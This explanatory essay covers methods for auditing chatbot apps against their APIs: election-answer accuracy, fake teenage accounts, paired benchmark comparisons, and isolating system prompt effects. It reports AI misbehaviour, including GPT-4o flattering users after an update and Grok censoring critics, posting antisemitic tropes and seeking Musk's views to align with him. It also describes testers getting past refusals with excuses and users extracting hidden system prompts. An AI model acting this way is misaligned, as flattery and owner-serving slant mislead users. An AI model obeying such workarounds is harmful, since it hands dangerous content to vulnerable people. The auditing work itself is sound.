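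Through the API, 45% of Gemini's answers were inaccurate before the first two elections and 60% before the third. Few users of the Gemini app would have seen such answers because, as AlgorithmWatch points out, its website was extremely effective at blocking election questions. The 60% figure would therefore greatly overstate the inaccuracy that app users saw. It is still useful for assessing the API, since a company that built a voting guide on it would have got the errors without the safeguard. For OpenAI's models, the inaccuracy rates were about 30% for GPT-3.5 and 14% for GPT-4o. ChatGPT's website didn't block election questions, so users could have seen such errors, although its system prompt or web search could have changed the answers.

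AlgorithmWatch also checked whether reporting a problem changed the product. It sent the companies its findings on the September 1 elections, then monitored answers about the September 22 election. Microsoft responded, and the share of questions that Copilot blocked rose from about 35% in August to about 80%. But Copilot still blocked some kinds of questions about parties or candidates only 2% of the time.

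This rise came around the time Stanusch and colleagues measured a fall to about 30%. Both results can be right, because AlgorithmWatch asked about German state elections that were imminent or had just happened, while Stanusch and colleagues asked, in English, Polish, Dutch and Romanian, about a European election held in June. Microsoft may have been adjusting the safeguard for each election, in which case a single moderation rate for Copilot would mean little.

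### Accounts posing as children

Auditors have also used test accounts to study what chatbots tell children. For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened three free ChatGPT accounts with a stated age of 13 and a US location. They invented a child for each: one depressed, one fixated on losing weight and one curious about alcohol and drugs. On each account, they worked through 20 prepared prompts in a conversation of up to two hours and followed some of the chatbot's suggestions for what to ask next. If ChatGPT refused, they tried again with an excuse, such as saying the question was for a presentation. They classed responses to 45 of the 60 prompts as harmful, meaning the responses could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour.

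The report's headline figure, 53%, came from the API rather than from these accounts. The researchers sent the same 60 prompts to the API 20 times each and labelled 638 of the 1,200 responses harmful. The API had no age setting, so apart from hints in the prompts, such as mentions of school or parents, nothing identified the sender as a child. The 53% therefore measures how often the API's answers to these prompts were labelled harmful, regardless of who sent them.

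Over those 20 attempts, 36 of the 60 prompts produced at least one harmful response, compared with 45 in the app. The Center suggests the app's system prompt may have made the model more compliant. The long conversations and the second attempts after refusals could also explain the gap.

In October 2025, the Center published a test of GPT-5. Futurism reported that the researchers labelled 63 of 120 responses harmful, compared with 52 of 120 for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI replied that they had used the API, which lacks ChatGPT's extra protections, such as routing to safer models and parental controls. This is a fair objection to claims about what teenagers see in the app, but it doesn't affect the result as a finding about the API.

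The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Killer Apps*, a 2026 investigation with CNN, compared ten chatbots. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, the researchers created accounts for 13-year-olds in the US and Ireland and ran 18 scenarios about planning attacks. They collected 720 responses, an average of four per scenario from each chatbot. Eight of the ten helped. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Perplexity assisted in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged the user in 76%.

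These figures can't be read as a ranking of ten models, because an app's name doesn't show whose model wrote the answer, and each company adds its own prompts, search and filters. In December 2024, AI Forensics listed Copilot as running on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Perplexity as running on Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, though Perplexity may have changed models by the time of the test.

In November 2026 the Center published a test of ChatGPT's newer protections for children. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that 41% of responses were harmful, or 82% when the researchers used simple workarounds. ChatGPT also failed to alert parents in almost every case where it should have. A month earlier, Chatterjee's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reported similar results from Common Sense Media, which found that most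 of the teen version's safeguards failed, including alerts to parents about self-harm.

A missing alert is purely a fault in the product, because software around the model has to contact the parent. Harmful text that reaches a test account is more informative about the model, because some model behind the app wrote it and every filter let it through. If the 41% came from the app, and the filters only ever removed harmful text, then the models' own harmful rate on those prompts was at least 41% under the app's conditions. It could have been much higher, because the 59% that looked safe may include responses that a filter replaced. These results also can't show how the same model would respond to an adult or under another company's system prompt.

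Companies also use this method on each other. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) covers reports that Meta contractors used fake teenage accounts to test ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI.

### Bot checks, costs and donated conversations

Bot detection affects which products get a thorough audit. AI Forensics' election audit sent 2,000 queries to Copilot and 100 each to Gemini and ChatGPT, because the group had built its scraping software for Copilot. A company that blocks scripts, whatever its reasons, reduces the evidence about its own product. Scraping may also breach a site's terms of service.

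Copying chats by hand gets past most bot checks but is slow. An audit that covers every combination of two ages, three countries and two subscriptions needs 12 accounts. Asking 100 prompts five times on each account produces 6,000 chats, which take 200 hours to collect at two minutes each. Someone then has to label the responses. For *Fake Friend*, researchers read all 1,200 API responses, a second researcher checked the labels and a third helped settle disagreements. The obvious ways to save money are to use fewer accounts or fewer repeats. The Center used one account per invented child, and AI Forensics asked Copilot each question only twice.

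Real users' conversations could fill some of the gaps. In what Sandvig and colleagues call a noninvasive user audit, people answer questions about what they did online, or share their queries and the results. A donated chat can come from an account with years of real history, which a test account can't reproduce, and collecting it doesn't disturb the platform. Surveys on some subjects have had error rates as high as 50%, so saved pages or a browser plug-in work better than people's memory.

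Donation has other weaknesses. The volunteers may not resemble other users, and people are reluctant to share anything about their health or money. Chats about self-harm, which auditors of child safety most need to see, are presumably among the hardest to obtain. Sandvig and colleagues also warn that it is difficult to infer causes without assigning users to conditions at random. If teenagers' donated chats contain fewer blocks than adults' chats, the teenagers may have asked different questions.

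A company's usage records don't depend on volunteers. Microsoft gave AlgorithmWatch basic figures for Copilot after a data access request, which showed a few thousand queries probably related to the elections in the four days around each vote. An auditor can use such figures to estimate how many people a fault might reach. But AlgorithmWatch had little opportunity to ask for more data once it had seen the first batch.

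## Comparing the app with the API

An auditor can bypass some of the app's layers by sending the same prompts to both the app and the API. AI Forensics made this comparison for Gemini's election safeguard, but the two sets of answers were eleven weeks apart. In a paired design, the auditor sends each prompt to the app and the closest API model at the same time, then compares the two answers.

### What the pairs measure

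Give every answer a score, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. If *A* is the score through the API and *U* is the score in the app, then

gap = average of (*A* − *U*) over all prompts.

A hard question lowers the scores of both the app and the API, so its difficulty largely cancels out in the comparison. Sending both prompts at the same time also keeps changes over time from looking like differences between the app and the API.

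The remaining difference between the app's and the API's answers is the combined effect of everything that differs between the two, including the app's system prompt, filters, router, tools and sampling settings. The app may also run a version of the model with different weights, and outsiders can seldom rule this out because companies rarely reveal which checkpoint produced an answer. The effects of these layers can cancel out, so the measured difference may be zero even when several layers are active.

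### Seven systems and nine benchmarks

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) ran the first large, controlled test of this kind in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Between March and May 2026, they compared seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the closest API models on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Six cover science, school maths, general knowledge, common misconceptions and common sense. The other three cover social bias, expert knowledge and sycophancy, the tendency to side with whoever is asking.

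The researchers' software switched off memory and custom instructions, chose the model, opened a new chat and typed in the question. It waited until every app and API session was ready, then submitted the question in all of them within seconds. The researchers asked each question five times and rotated the runs across several test accounts. They converted the answers to plain text so that the app's formatting couldn't affect the scoring. They collected about 102,000 answers.

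To estimate the average gap, they used a mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that separates the difference of interest from other reasons why scores vary. In simplified form, it is

score = β₀ + β₁*x* + benchmark + (benchmark × *x*) + system + question + noise,

where *x* is 1 for an API answer and 0 for an app answer. β₀ is the typical score in the app, and β₁ is the number of points that the API adds. The benchmark, system and question terms allow for harder benchmarks, better systems and trickier questions. The term in brackets lets the API's advantage be larger on some benchmarks than on others. The question term also prevents the regression from treating five answers to one question as if they were answers to five different questions.

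On average, the API scored 3.4 percentage points higher than the app, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6. A second method, which resampled the questions but kept the nine benchmarks fixed, gave a gap of 3.2 points and a much narrower interval of 2.8 to 3.6. The first interval is wider because it allows for how much the gap varies between benchmarks. The estimate of the average gap is therefore quite precise for these nine benchmarks, but the gap on another benchmark could be very different.

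The API's advantage ranged from 0.3 points on the science questions to 11.9 on the sycophancy test. Without the sycophancy test, the average advantage across benchmarks would fall from about 3.5 points to 2.4. That test uses pairs of posts in which someone asks whether they behaved badly, where the writer was at fault in only one of the two. A model passes unless it sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 73% of the time through the API and 44% in the app.

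App and API scores differed by a statistically significant amount in 42 of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, and the API scored higher in 40 of those. One exception was GPT-5.3 Instant, which scored about three points higher in the app on a sentence-completion test. Answers through the API were also more consistent. Two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time in the app.

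The apps' answers were wrong more often, but none of this is evidence that the apps filter more. Wang and colleagues left refusals and other unusable answers out of the scoring, and they could still score 99.9% of the responses.

The API results were also a poor guide to which system did best in the app. The average rank correlation between the two channels was 0.52 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). Much of the change in rank probably comes from near-ties, though. The correlation was 0.11 on a general-knowledge benchmark where scores ranged only from about 92% to 96%, but 0.96 on the expert-knowledge test, where they ranged from about 12% to 63%. An auditor can therefore be fairly confident that a large difference between two models will carry over to their apps, but not that a difference of one or two points will.

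### Rebuilding the app through the API

To find out why the app and the API give different results, an auditor could add parts of the app's setup to the API until the difference disappeared. Wang and colleagues tried this with system prompts and the settings that developers can change.

For five of the seven systems, the researchers put publicly circulated texts, said to be the companies' own system prompts, before the same questions. The average absolute gap between the app and the API, regardless of which did better, barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. The individual results in the appendix give smaller averages, about 3.8 and 4.2 points, but also show little change.

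When the same individual results are averaged with the direction of each difference included, the added prompts reduce the API's average advantage from 3.4 points to about 0.5. The prompts brought the API's overall score close to the app's, but they changed different answers from the ones that had caused the gap. For example, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 88% on sentence completion through the API and 91% in the app, but the added prompt lowered its API score to 63%. On the sycophancy test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79% through the API and 68% in the app, and the added prompt raised its API score to 88%, further from the app's. An auditor who looked only at the overall average would wrongly conclude that the system prompt explained the gap.

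The real system prompts may still explain why the app and the API differ, because the circulated texts that failed to reproduce the app's behaviour may have been incomplete or out of date. Those texts did make the API about as inconsistent as the app, so long instructions may explain that part of the difference.

The researchers also varied the temperature, another sampling setting called top-p, and how much the model could reason before answering. They tested four models on two benchmarks, the bias test and sentence completion. Changing the sampling settings never affected accuracy significantly, and changing the reasoning budget did in one of eight cases. However, these two benchmarks didn't have the largest gaps between the app and the API. On a test of choosing the word that fits a blank in a sentence, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in the app, and a smaller reasoning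 budget in the app could still explain that difference.

Wang and colleagues' appendix sorts the possible causes into nine layers. The table below condenses their list and adds some remaining doubts.

| Layer | What the researchers did | What might still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Sent identical plain text | Little |
| Account and routing | Kept the subscription fixed for each company and compared accounts | Hidden routing, or experiments on some users |
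| User context | Turned off memory and custom instructions and used new browser profiles | Little, unless the app uses signals beyond these settings |
| System prompt | Tried publicly circulated versions | The real, current text |
| Sampling and reasoning | Varied the settings on two benchmarks | The app's actual settings |
| Serving system | Submitted prompts at the same time | The hardware and software that run the model |
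| Weights | Matched model names and documentation | The exact checkpoint |
| Tools | Turned them off, or told Gemini not to search the web | Whether Gemini always complied |
| Output processing | Converted answers to plain text | Filtering or editing before the text appeared |

The weights and the serving system are the biggest gaps in this list because outsiders can't see or vary them. For instance, a company could run the app on a compressed copy of the model to save money. That would slightly lower accuracy across many subjects, and no system prompt added to the API would reproduce the drop.

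### Are apps stricter?

Apps usually have more safeguards than APIs, so an auditor might expect apps to withhold more. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 sensitive statements and questions about religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality, and topics such as violence and drugs. During one week in October 2025, the researchers sent each one to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both the app and the API, for a total of 400 responses.

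GPT-4o judged which response in each pair was more moderated. It chose the app's response in 18% of pairs for both Gemini and ChatGPT, and the API's response in 9% of pairs for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT. It rated the responses in the remaining pairs as equally moderated or not moderated.

These figures are the shares of pairs in which one channel was stricter, although the abstract of *Dual Standards* presents them as the share of responses that were moderated. Adding the pairs in which GPT-4o found both responses equally moderated gives the share of responses with any moderation. For Gemini, this is 84% in the app and 75% through the API, and for ChatGPT it is 74% and 69%.

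With only 100 pairs per system, these differences could easily be chance. If neither channel were stricter, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 would occur about 12% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 18 to 13 about 47% of the time. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, found a much larger difference, rating the app as stricter in 42% of Gemini pairs and 78% of ChatGPT pairs, and the API as stricter in 6% and 5%. A separate classifier, which labelled each response by itself, reversed the result for Gemini. It labelled 78% of app responses and 89% of API responses as moderated. The judges often disagreed, and the size of the gap depends on which judge or classifier is used, as does its direction for Gemini.

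The researchers also introduced a difference between the two channels themselves. They told the models to act as an expert at responding to statements, but they put this instruction in the system prompt when using the API and at the start of the user's message when using the app. Because OpenAI's models rank a developer's instructions above a user's, the instruction may have pushed ChatGPT's model harder to respond through the API. That would make the app look stricter even if its own layers had no effect. Putting the instruction in the user's message both times would have avoided the problem.

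*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied longer conversations and found gaps between the app and the API that differed for GPT-4o and GPT-5. The researchers ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, 14 with each model through the app and 14 through the API. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who was drawn to conspiracy theories, showed signs of mania or explored speculative ideas. Two research assistants graded each reply for harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. They rated each instance from 1 to 3, and the scores below are the average totals per reply.

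| Model | Behaviour | API | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Harmful | 12.70 | 7.40 |
| GPT-4o | Helpful | 0.29 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5 | Harmful | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| GPT-5 | Helpful | 5.05 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o behaved much better in the app than through the API, while GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the app. The GPT-5 difference of 0.31 is well within noise, since the standard errors on its harmful scores were 0.65 for the API and 0.42 for the app. Still, an auditor who applied the GPT-4o gap to GPT-5 would have badly overestimated how much the app improved the newer model's behaviour.

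These conversations were also less closely matched than single questions. Each pair started with the same message, but Kimi K2 then reacted to whatever the chatbot wrote, so the two conversations could diverge. That probably didn't cause the GPT-4o gap, because its API replies were already more delusional and more dramatic than its app replies at the start. After about turn 15, the app and API replies looked similar. A system prompt whose influence fades as a chat gets longer could explain this, although the study didn't test that.

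Other comparisons have also found no consistent direction. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models and found lower hostility scores through the API than in the app, the opposite of what we would expect if the app had stricter safeguards. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 75 through the API, with almost no variation, but 13 of its 15 answers on the web were 0. In the same round, Gemini 3 gave higher scores on the web than through the API. There is no standard correction for turning an API result into an estimate for the app.

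### When a different model answers

In May and June 2026, Steel and colleagues audited chatbots under Canada's proposed online-harms law. They had a model try to obtain harmful content from the chatbots over several turns, with about 60 runs for each channel. ChatGPT produced the content in 62% of runs through the API and 38% in the app. With this many runs, the 24-point difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is impossible to tell whether the app's safeguards caused it.

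However, the two channels used different models. The API ran GPT-5.3-chat, while the researchers' free ChatGPT account received the smaller GPT-5.3-mini 93% of the time and the more capable GPT-5.5 the rest of the time. If GPT-5.3-mini would have failed in about 38% of runs without the app's other layers, those layers had almost no effect, but if it would have failed in about 62%, they account for almost the whole gap. Steel and colleagues recognised this and did not attribute the gap to either the models or the layers. An auditor would need results from GPT-5.3-mini outside the app to separate the two.

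Gemini failed in 62% of runs through the API and 67% in the app. The app's layers could still have had an effect despite this small gap. With 60 runs in each channel, the data are compatible with an app failure rate from about 12 points lower to 22 points higher than the API's. The app also used a lighter model 40% of the time. If that model was easier to mislead, the app's safeguards could have offset the extra failures.

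A stable average can also hide large changes in individual categories. Google released a new Gemini Flash model during the audit, so the researchers repeated the API tests on it. The overall failure rate rose only from 58% to 62%, but failures on self-harm fell from 10 of 12 runs to 4 of 12, and failures on cyberbullying rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. An app's layers could cause equally large shifts in both directions and leave the average gap between the app and the API near zero.

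Steel and colleagues also matched the two channels less closely than Wang and colleagues did in other ways. Their app and API attempts had the same goal but not exactly the same wording, and they sent the API requests through a broker. Their free accounts may also have received smaller models than paid accounts would. Wang and colleagues used only paid accounts, so their 3.4-point gap may not apply to free users.

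A change of model could also explain part of the GPT-4o result. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router in ChatGPT that could send sensitive messages to a different model. Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that the router applied to the API, which they tested in early October. If they tested the app around the same time, some of the milder replies under GPT-4o's name may have come from another model.

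Even an API endpoint meant to match the app can change over time. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 through an endpoint that, according to OpenAI, pointed to the version then used in ChatGPT. They compared their October results with those from an earlier benchmark, which had used the same 14 openings in August. The endpoint's harmful behaviour outweighed its helpful behaviour by about ten to one in August, and by October that ratio had roughly reversed. The behaviour of GPT-4o's endpoint hardly changed.

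The reversal is a strong reason to send each prompt to the app and the API at the same time. An auditor who compared the August API results with an October test of the app would have found a very large gap for GPT-5, even though the October API and app results were close. Repeating a small set of prompts throughout the test would help detect such a change, and model identity tests can check whether the weights changed.

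### Subtracting the ordinary difference

Even if the timing and the model match, an app may seem more guarded about sensitive subjects because it answers everything differently. In Lipphardt and colleagues' data, Gemini's API responses were on average 34% longer than its app responses, while ChatGPT's app responses were about twice as long as its API responses. A judge could mistake a short answer for an evasive one, or count the extra warnings in a long answer as moderation.

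Auditors can correct for this by also sending neutral prompts and measuring the gap between the app and the API on those. For example, an auditor could send 200 sensitive and 200 neutral prompts to each, and a judge could label each answer as guarded or direct.

| Prompts | Guarded in the app | Guarded through the API | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 58% | 40% | 18 points |
| Neutral | 26% | 20% | 6 points |

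The app is more guarded even on neutral subjects, perhaps because its system prompt asks for brief answers. Subtracting this ordinary difference gives

(58 − 40) − (26 − 20) = 12 points.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Here it suggests that 12 of the 18 points are specific to sensitive subjects.

The calculation assumes that the ordinary difference adds the same number of points to both kinds of prompt. To make this plausible, the auditor should match the prompts in length, form and difficulty. For example, the auditor could pair a question about how to join a protest movement with one about how to join a chess club. If the neutral prompts were all requests for recipes, the comparison would mix the effects of subject and type of request.

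The assumption fails when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. Suppose the neutral prompts are so easy that neither channel ever gives a guarded answer. The gap between them on these prompts is then zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. The auditor would attribute all 18 points to sensitive subjects, including the 6 that come from the app's general style.

Very sensitive prompts cause the opposite problem. If 95% of the API's answers to them are guarded, the app's rate can be at most 5 points higher. If the app's rate is 99%, the gap is 4 points, and subtracting the 6-point gap on neutral prompts leaves −2. The app would appear slightly less guarded about the most sensitive subjects than its general style predicts, only because its rate can't exceed 100%.

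An auditor can check for this by comparing odds instead of percentages. On the very sensitive prompts, the API gives 19 guarded answers for every direct one and the app gives 99, so the app's odds are about 5.2 times as high. On the neutral prompts, they are about 1.4 times as high. By odds, the gap between the app and the API is much larger on the very sensitive prompts, whereas subtracting percentages made it look larger on the neutral ones. When the two methods disagree, the auditor needs new prompts that get a mix of direct and guarded answers in both channels.

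The subtraction also adds noise, because it combines the errors in four measured rates. With 200 prompts of each kind, the margin of error on the 12 points would be about 13 points if the four rates were independent, so the true value could be zero. With 1,000 of each, the margin would be about 6 points. Pairing can narrow it further if the same prompts tend to produce guarded answers in both channels.

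Lipphardt and colleagues included no harmless statements, a limitation they acknowledge, so nobody can make this calculation with their data. Wang and colleagues' results allow a rough version for Claude Haiku 4.5. Its score on the sycophancy test was 28 points lower in the app than through the API, but its average gap on the six general benchmarks was less than 1 point. Something about the app therefore affected this kind of personal judgement in particular, rather than making Haiku worse at everything. The system prompt could be the cause, since Haiku wasn't one of the five systems on which the researchers tried a circulated prompt.

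Even a well-measured difference of gaps can't show whether the cause is the app's filters and prompts or its model weights. If the company gave the app a checkpoint with extra training on sensitive subjects, the auditor would see the same 12-point difference.

### Reading a gap

The comparison is most informative when the API answers a prompt that the app doesn't. This shows that the model behind the API can answer under those conditions. If the app runs the same weights, something outside the weights stopped or changed the answer. The cause could be a filter or a system prompt that leads the model to refuse, and auditors can't tell which from this comparison.

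If both the app and the API decline a request, the simplest explanation is that the model was trained to refuse it. But the company may run the same filter on both, so the auditor still has to check whether the responses came from a filter or from the model.

The app sometimes answers a request that the API doesn't, even when the same filter acts on both. Claude Fable 5's app, for example, may pass a blocked request to another model. Counting answers would make the API look stricter, although the difference is in what happens after the block.

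An auditor who can't establish that the app and the API use the same weights should name both channels in the finding and leave the cause open. The auditor could report that "on these dates, the app's answer rate on these prompts was 18 percentage points lower than this API endpoint's", but not that "the app's safeguards stopped 18% of answers", because different weights could also explain the gap.

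This comparison is impossible for products without a public API, such as Meta AI when Steel and colleagues tested it. They found that its app failed in 5% of runs and blocked the conversation in 87%, but without an API they could not see what the model would have written.

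## Measuring the effect of the system prompt

Outsiders have a better chance of isolating the system prompt than any other layer that can make an app behave differently from an API, because the prompt is ordinary text. Getting an accurate copy is the hard part, but an auditor who has one can put it before the same questions through the API and see whether the app's behaviour appears.

### Finding the text

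Few companies publish their system prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI developers on evidence up to June 2026, found that only Anthropic and xAI, the maker of Grok, disclosed any for their deployed models. OpenAI and Google disclosed none. Both have signed the EU's AI Code of Practice, which commits them to reporting each model's system prompt, but only to the regulator.

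Anthropic has published prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps, with dated changes, since August 2024. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, points out that the company doesn't do the same for Claude Code or Claude Cowork. Even for the apps, the published text is only part of the model's input. Willison asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations, which the published prompt no longer mentioned. The model described detailed rules for using it and attributed them to text that the app adds for tools, memory and search. A model's account of its own prompt can be wrong, but the Future of Life Institute also notes that Anthropic's published prompts leave out the tool descriptions.

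xAI posts its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In June 2026 its latest update was six months old, and the newest version listed was for Grok 4, although the Index assessed Grok 4.1. xAI started publishing after two incidents in which someone changed Grok's prompt without authorisation.

For other products, auditors have to rely on unofficial copies of the system prompt. Users sometimes get a model to reveal its hidden instructions and post them online. Analysts use these copies even when an official text exists. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) links to one in a public collection of leaked prompts.

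A copy of a system prompt may be incomplete, out of date, or from another product. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison describes a case from July 2025 in which a user of xAI's most expensive model could get only fragments of its prompt. At first this looked like deliberate concealment, but Willison later added two other possible explanations. A display fault might have hidden the rest, or the model might have searched the web and found the prompt for the ordinary Grok 4. Nobody outside xAI could tell which explanation was right.

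An auditor can check part of a copy of a system prompt by looking for its oddest details in the app's answers. Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. The model declines to draw Sonic, a video-game character, and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison sent the same request to the app, it also offered a skateboarding axolotl. A model that hadn't read the example would be very unlikely to choose that animal, so the passage was almost certainly in the prompt. The test can't show whether the rest of the copy is complete, or whether the model would have declined to draw Sonic without the example.

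### Adding and removing the prompt

The auditor runs the same questions through the API several times, with different amounts of the prompt included, to find out what the prompt changes. Fable 5.1's published prompt has a passage on illegal drugs that suits this test. It instructs the model to explain overdose signs and dangerous interactions, but to decline to give specific advice on doses, timing or combinations.

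Suppose an auditor sends 200 questions about doses to the app and to the matching API model at the same time, with these invented results:

| Run | Share unanswered |
|---|---|
| App | 60% |
| API, no prompt from the auditor | 20% |
| API, full published prompt | 52% |
| API, published prompt without the drug passage | 26% |
| API, drug passage alone | 48% |

The full prompt raises the API's rate of unanswered questions by 32 points, and removing the drug passage lowers it by 26, so the passage causes most of the prompt's effect on these questions. The app's rate is still 8 points higher than the API's with the full prompt. This gap could be chance, since its margin of error is about 10 points if the two samples are independent, or it could come from the unpublished blocks, a filter or different weights.

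If the API had left 60% unanswered with no system prompt, the behaviour would not depend on the app's prompt. The most likely source would be the weights, although a filter on the API or text that the API adds could have the same effect. The app's prompt might still serve as a redundant safeguard.

If the behaviour appears only when the auditor adds the prompt, the prompt is enough to produce it in this model. The clearest cases involve facts that the model could not have learned in training. In August 2026, Willison (2026) quoted a notice in Claude Opus 5's prompt about a suspension under US export controls. The events happened after the model's training data ended, so the model couldn't confirm them without the notice or a web search.

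If the behaviour never appears through the API, even with all the prompt text the auditor has, they have ruled out only that text as the cause. The cause may be in another layer or in a part of the prompt that they don't have.

As with whole layers, removing one passage at a time can miss the effects of overlapping rules, so the auditor should also test each passage alone. Removing text also shortens the prompt, which can itself affect the answers, so a careful auditor would replace the passage with neutral text of the same length.

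The auditor should also compare the app's and the API's answers to each question, because their averages can match even when their answers differ, as happened when Wang and colleagues tried circulated prompts.

A dated prompt history allows another test. Anthropic changed the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 on January 18, 2026 without releasing a new model. An auditor who had saved app responses from before that date could have repeated the questions afterwards and measured the effect of the change with all the unpublished blocks in place. This works only if no other layer changed at about the same time. The move from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is much harder to interpret. The new prompt dropped rules against encouraging users to depend on Claude, but the model changed as well, so a difference in behaviour could come from either change.

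### Where an instruction sits

The auditor has to put the copied text in the system prompt, because the same words may have a different effect in the user's message. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Position is Power*, using six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They described the user as a member of one of 50 groups, such as socialists, Christians or people with a chronic illness. They put the description in either the system prompt or the user's message, and either named the group or hinted at it through the person's tastes, habits and values. These choices made four conditions, and a fifth gave no information about the user.

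In the first experiment, each model wrote 200-word descriptions of all 50 groups for every kind of user. A classifier then scored how negative each description was. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the score when the model describes group *j* to a user from group *i*, the spread for group *j* is

*B*ⱼ = maxᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ − minᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ.

A large spread means that the model described the same group much more harshly to some users than to others. The researchers averaged the spread over all 50 groups and subtracted the average for the user's message from the average for the system prompt. These are the differences when the prompt stated the user's group outright:

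| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o-mini: −0.003 | GPT-4o: 0.127 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.335 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B: 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 0.197 |

Information in the system prompt led to a larger spread than the same information in the user's message in every model except GPT-4o-mini, where there was almost no difference. For example, when the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who "lack the courage and conviction to take a firm stand". When that information was in the user's message, the description was neutral.

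In the second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as choosing who should receive an organ transplant. In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, stating the user's group outright in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the no-information baseline than stating it in the user's message did.

However, these results don't isolate the effect of position, because the wording differed too. The system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message said only "I am" followed by the group. That instruction could explain much of the slanted language. Measuring the effect of position alone would have required identical sentences in both places. Lipphardt and colleagues' comparison of apps and APIs had the reverse problem, because the instruction was the same but its position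 differed.

### Prompt changes at xAI and a training change at OpenAI

When a chatbot suddenly starts behaving badly, outsiders often suspect that its system prompt is the cause. Two companies' accounts of incidents in 2025 show how hard this is to check from outside.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites xAI's statements on three Grok incidents that followed system prompt changes. In February 2025, Grok briefly censored unflattering mentions of Donald Trump and Elon Musk, xAI's owner. Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone. In May, another unauthorised change led Grok to make false claims about a "white genocide". In July, Grok posted antisemitic tropes, and xAI blamed prompt text that included an instruction to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

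xAI was already publishing its prompts by July, but Willison found that the blamed sentence had never appeared in them. An auditor who had tested the published prompt that week would have left out the very text that xAI held responsible. If the API had then behaved normally, the auditor might have concluded, wrongly on xAI's account, that the problem was in the weights.

xAI also fixed a fourth Grok problem by changing the prompt, but this one had a different cause. When users asked Grok 4 what it thought about a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions first. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI explained that the model had inferred that it should align with Musk or the company. A prompt can suppress a tendency that it didn't create, so fixing a problem by changing the prompt doesn't show that the old prompt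 caused it.

The same difficulty complicates the GPT-4o case. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to the model in ChatGPT that made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that its training had relied too heavily on short-term feedback, such as users' thumbs-up ratings. The company first changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the problem, and began restoring the earlier model on April 28.

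At the time, outsiders had good reason to blame the prompt. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". Willison obtained leaked copies of the prompt from before and after the fix and compared them in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The earlier copy instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. That instruction could plausibly encourage flattery, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it came from the prompt.

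To separate the two causes, an auditor would need to see both versions of the model with both prompts:

| | Prompt at launch | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Updated model** | ChatGPT after April 25 | ChatGPT between the prompt fix and the rollback |
| **Earlier model** | Needs a separate test | ChatGPT after the rollback, if the revised prompt stayed |

An auditor who asked the same questions every day could have compared the two combinations in the top row. If flattery had fallen only partly after the prompt fix, the remaining flattery would probably have come from the weights. There was little time to collect those answers, because OpenAI soon began restoring the earlier model.

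The auditor could have tested the missing combination by adding the leaked launch prompt to an older GPT-4o model through the API. Strong flattery from that model would have shown that the prompt alone was enough to cause it. Dated copies of the prompt would also have helped. If a copy from before April 25 contained the same instruction, the earlier model had already run with it without causing the same complaints, which would suggest that the update caused the flattery.

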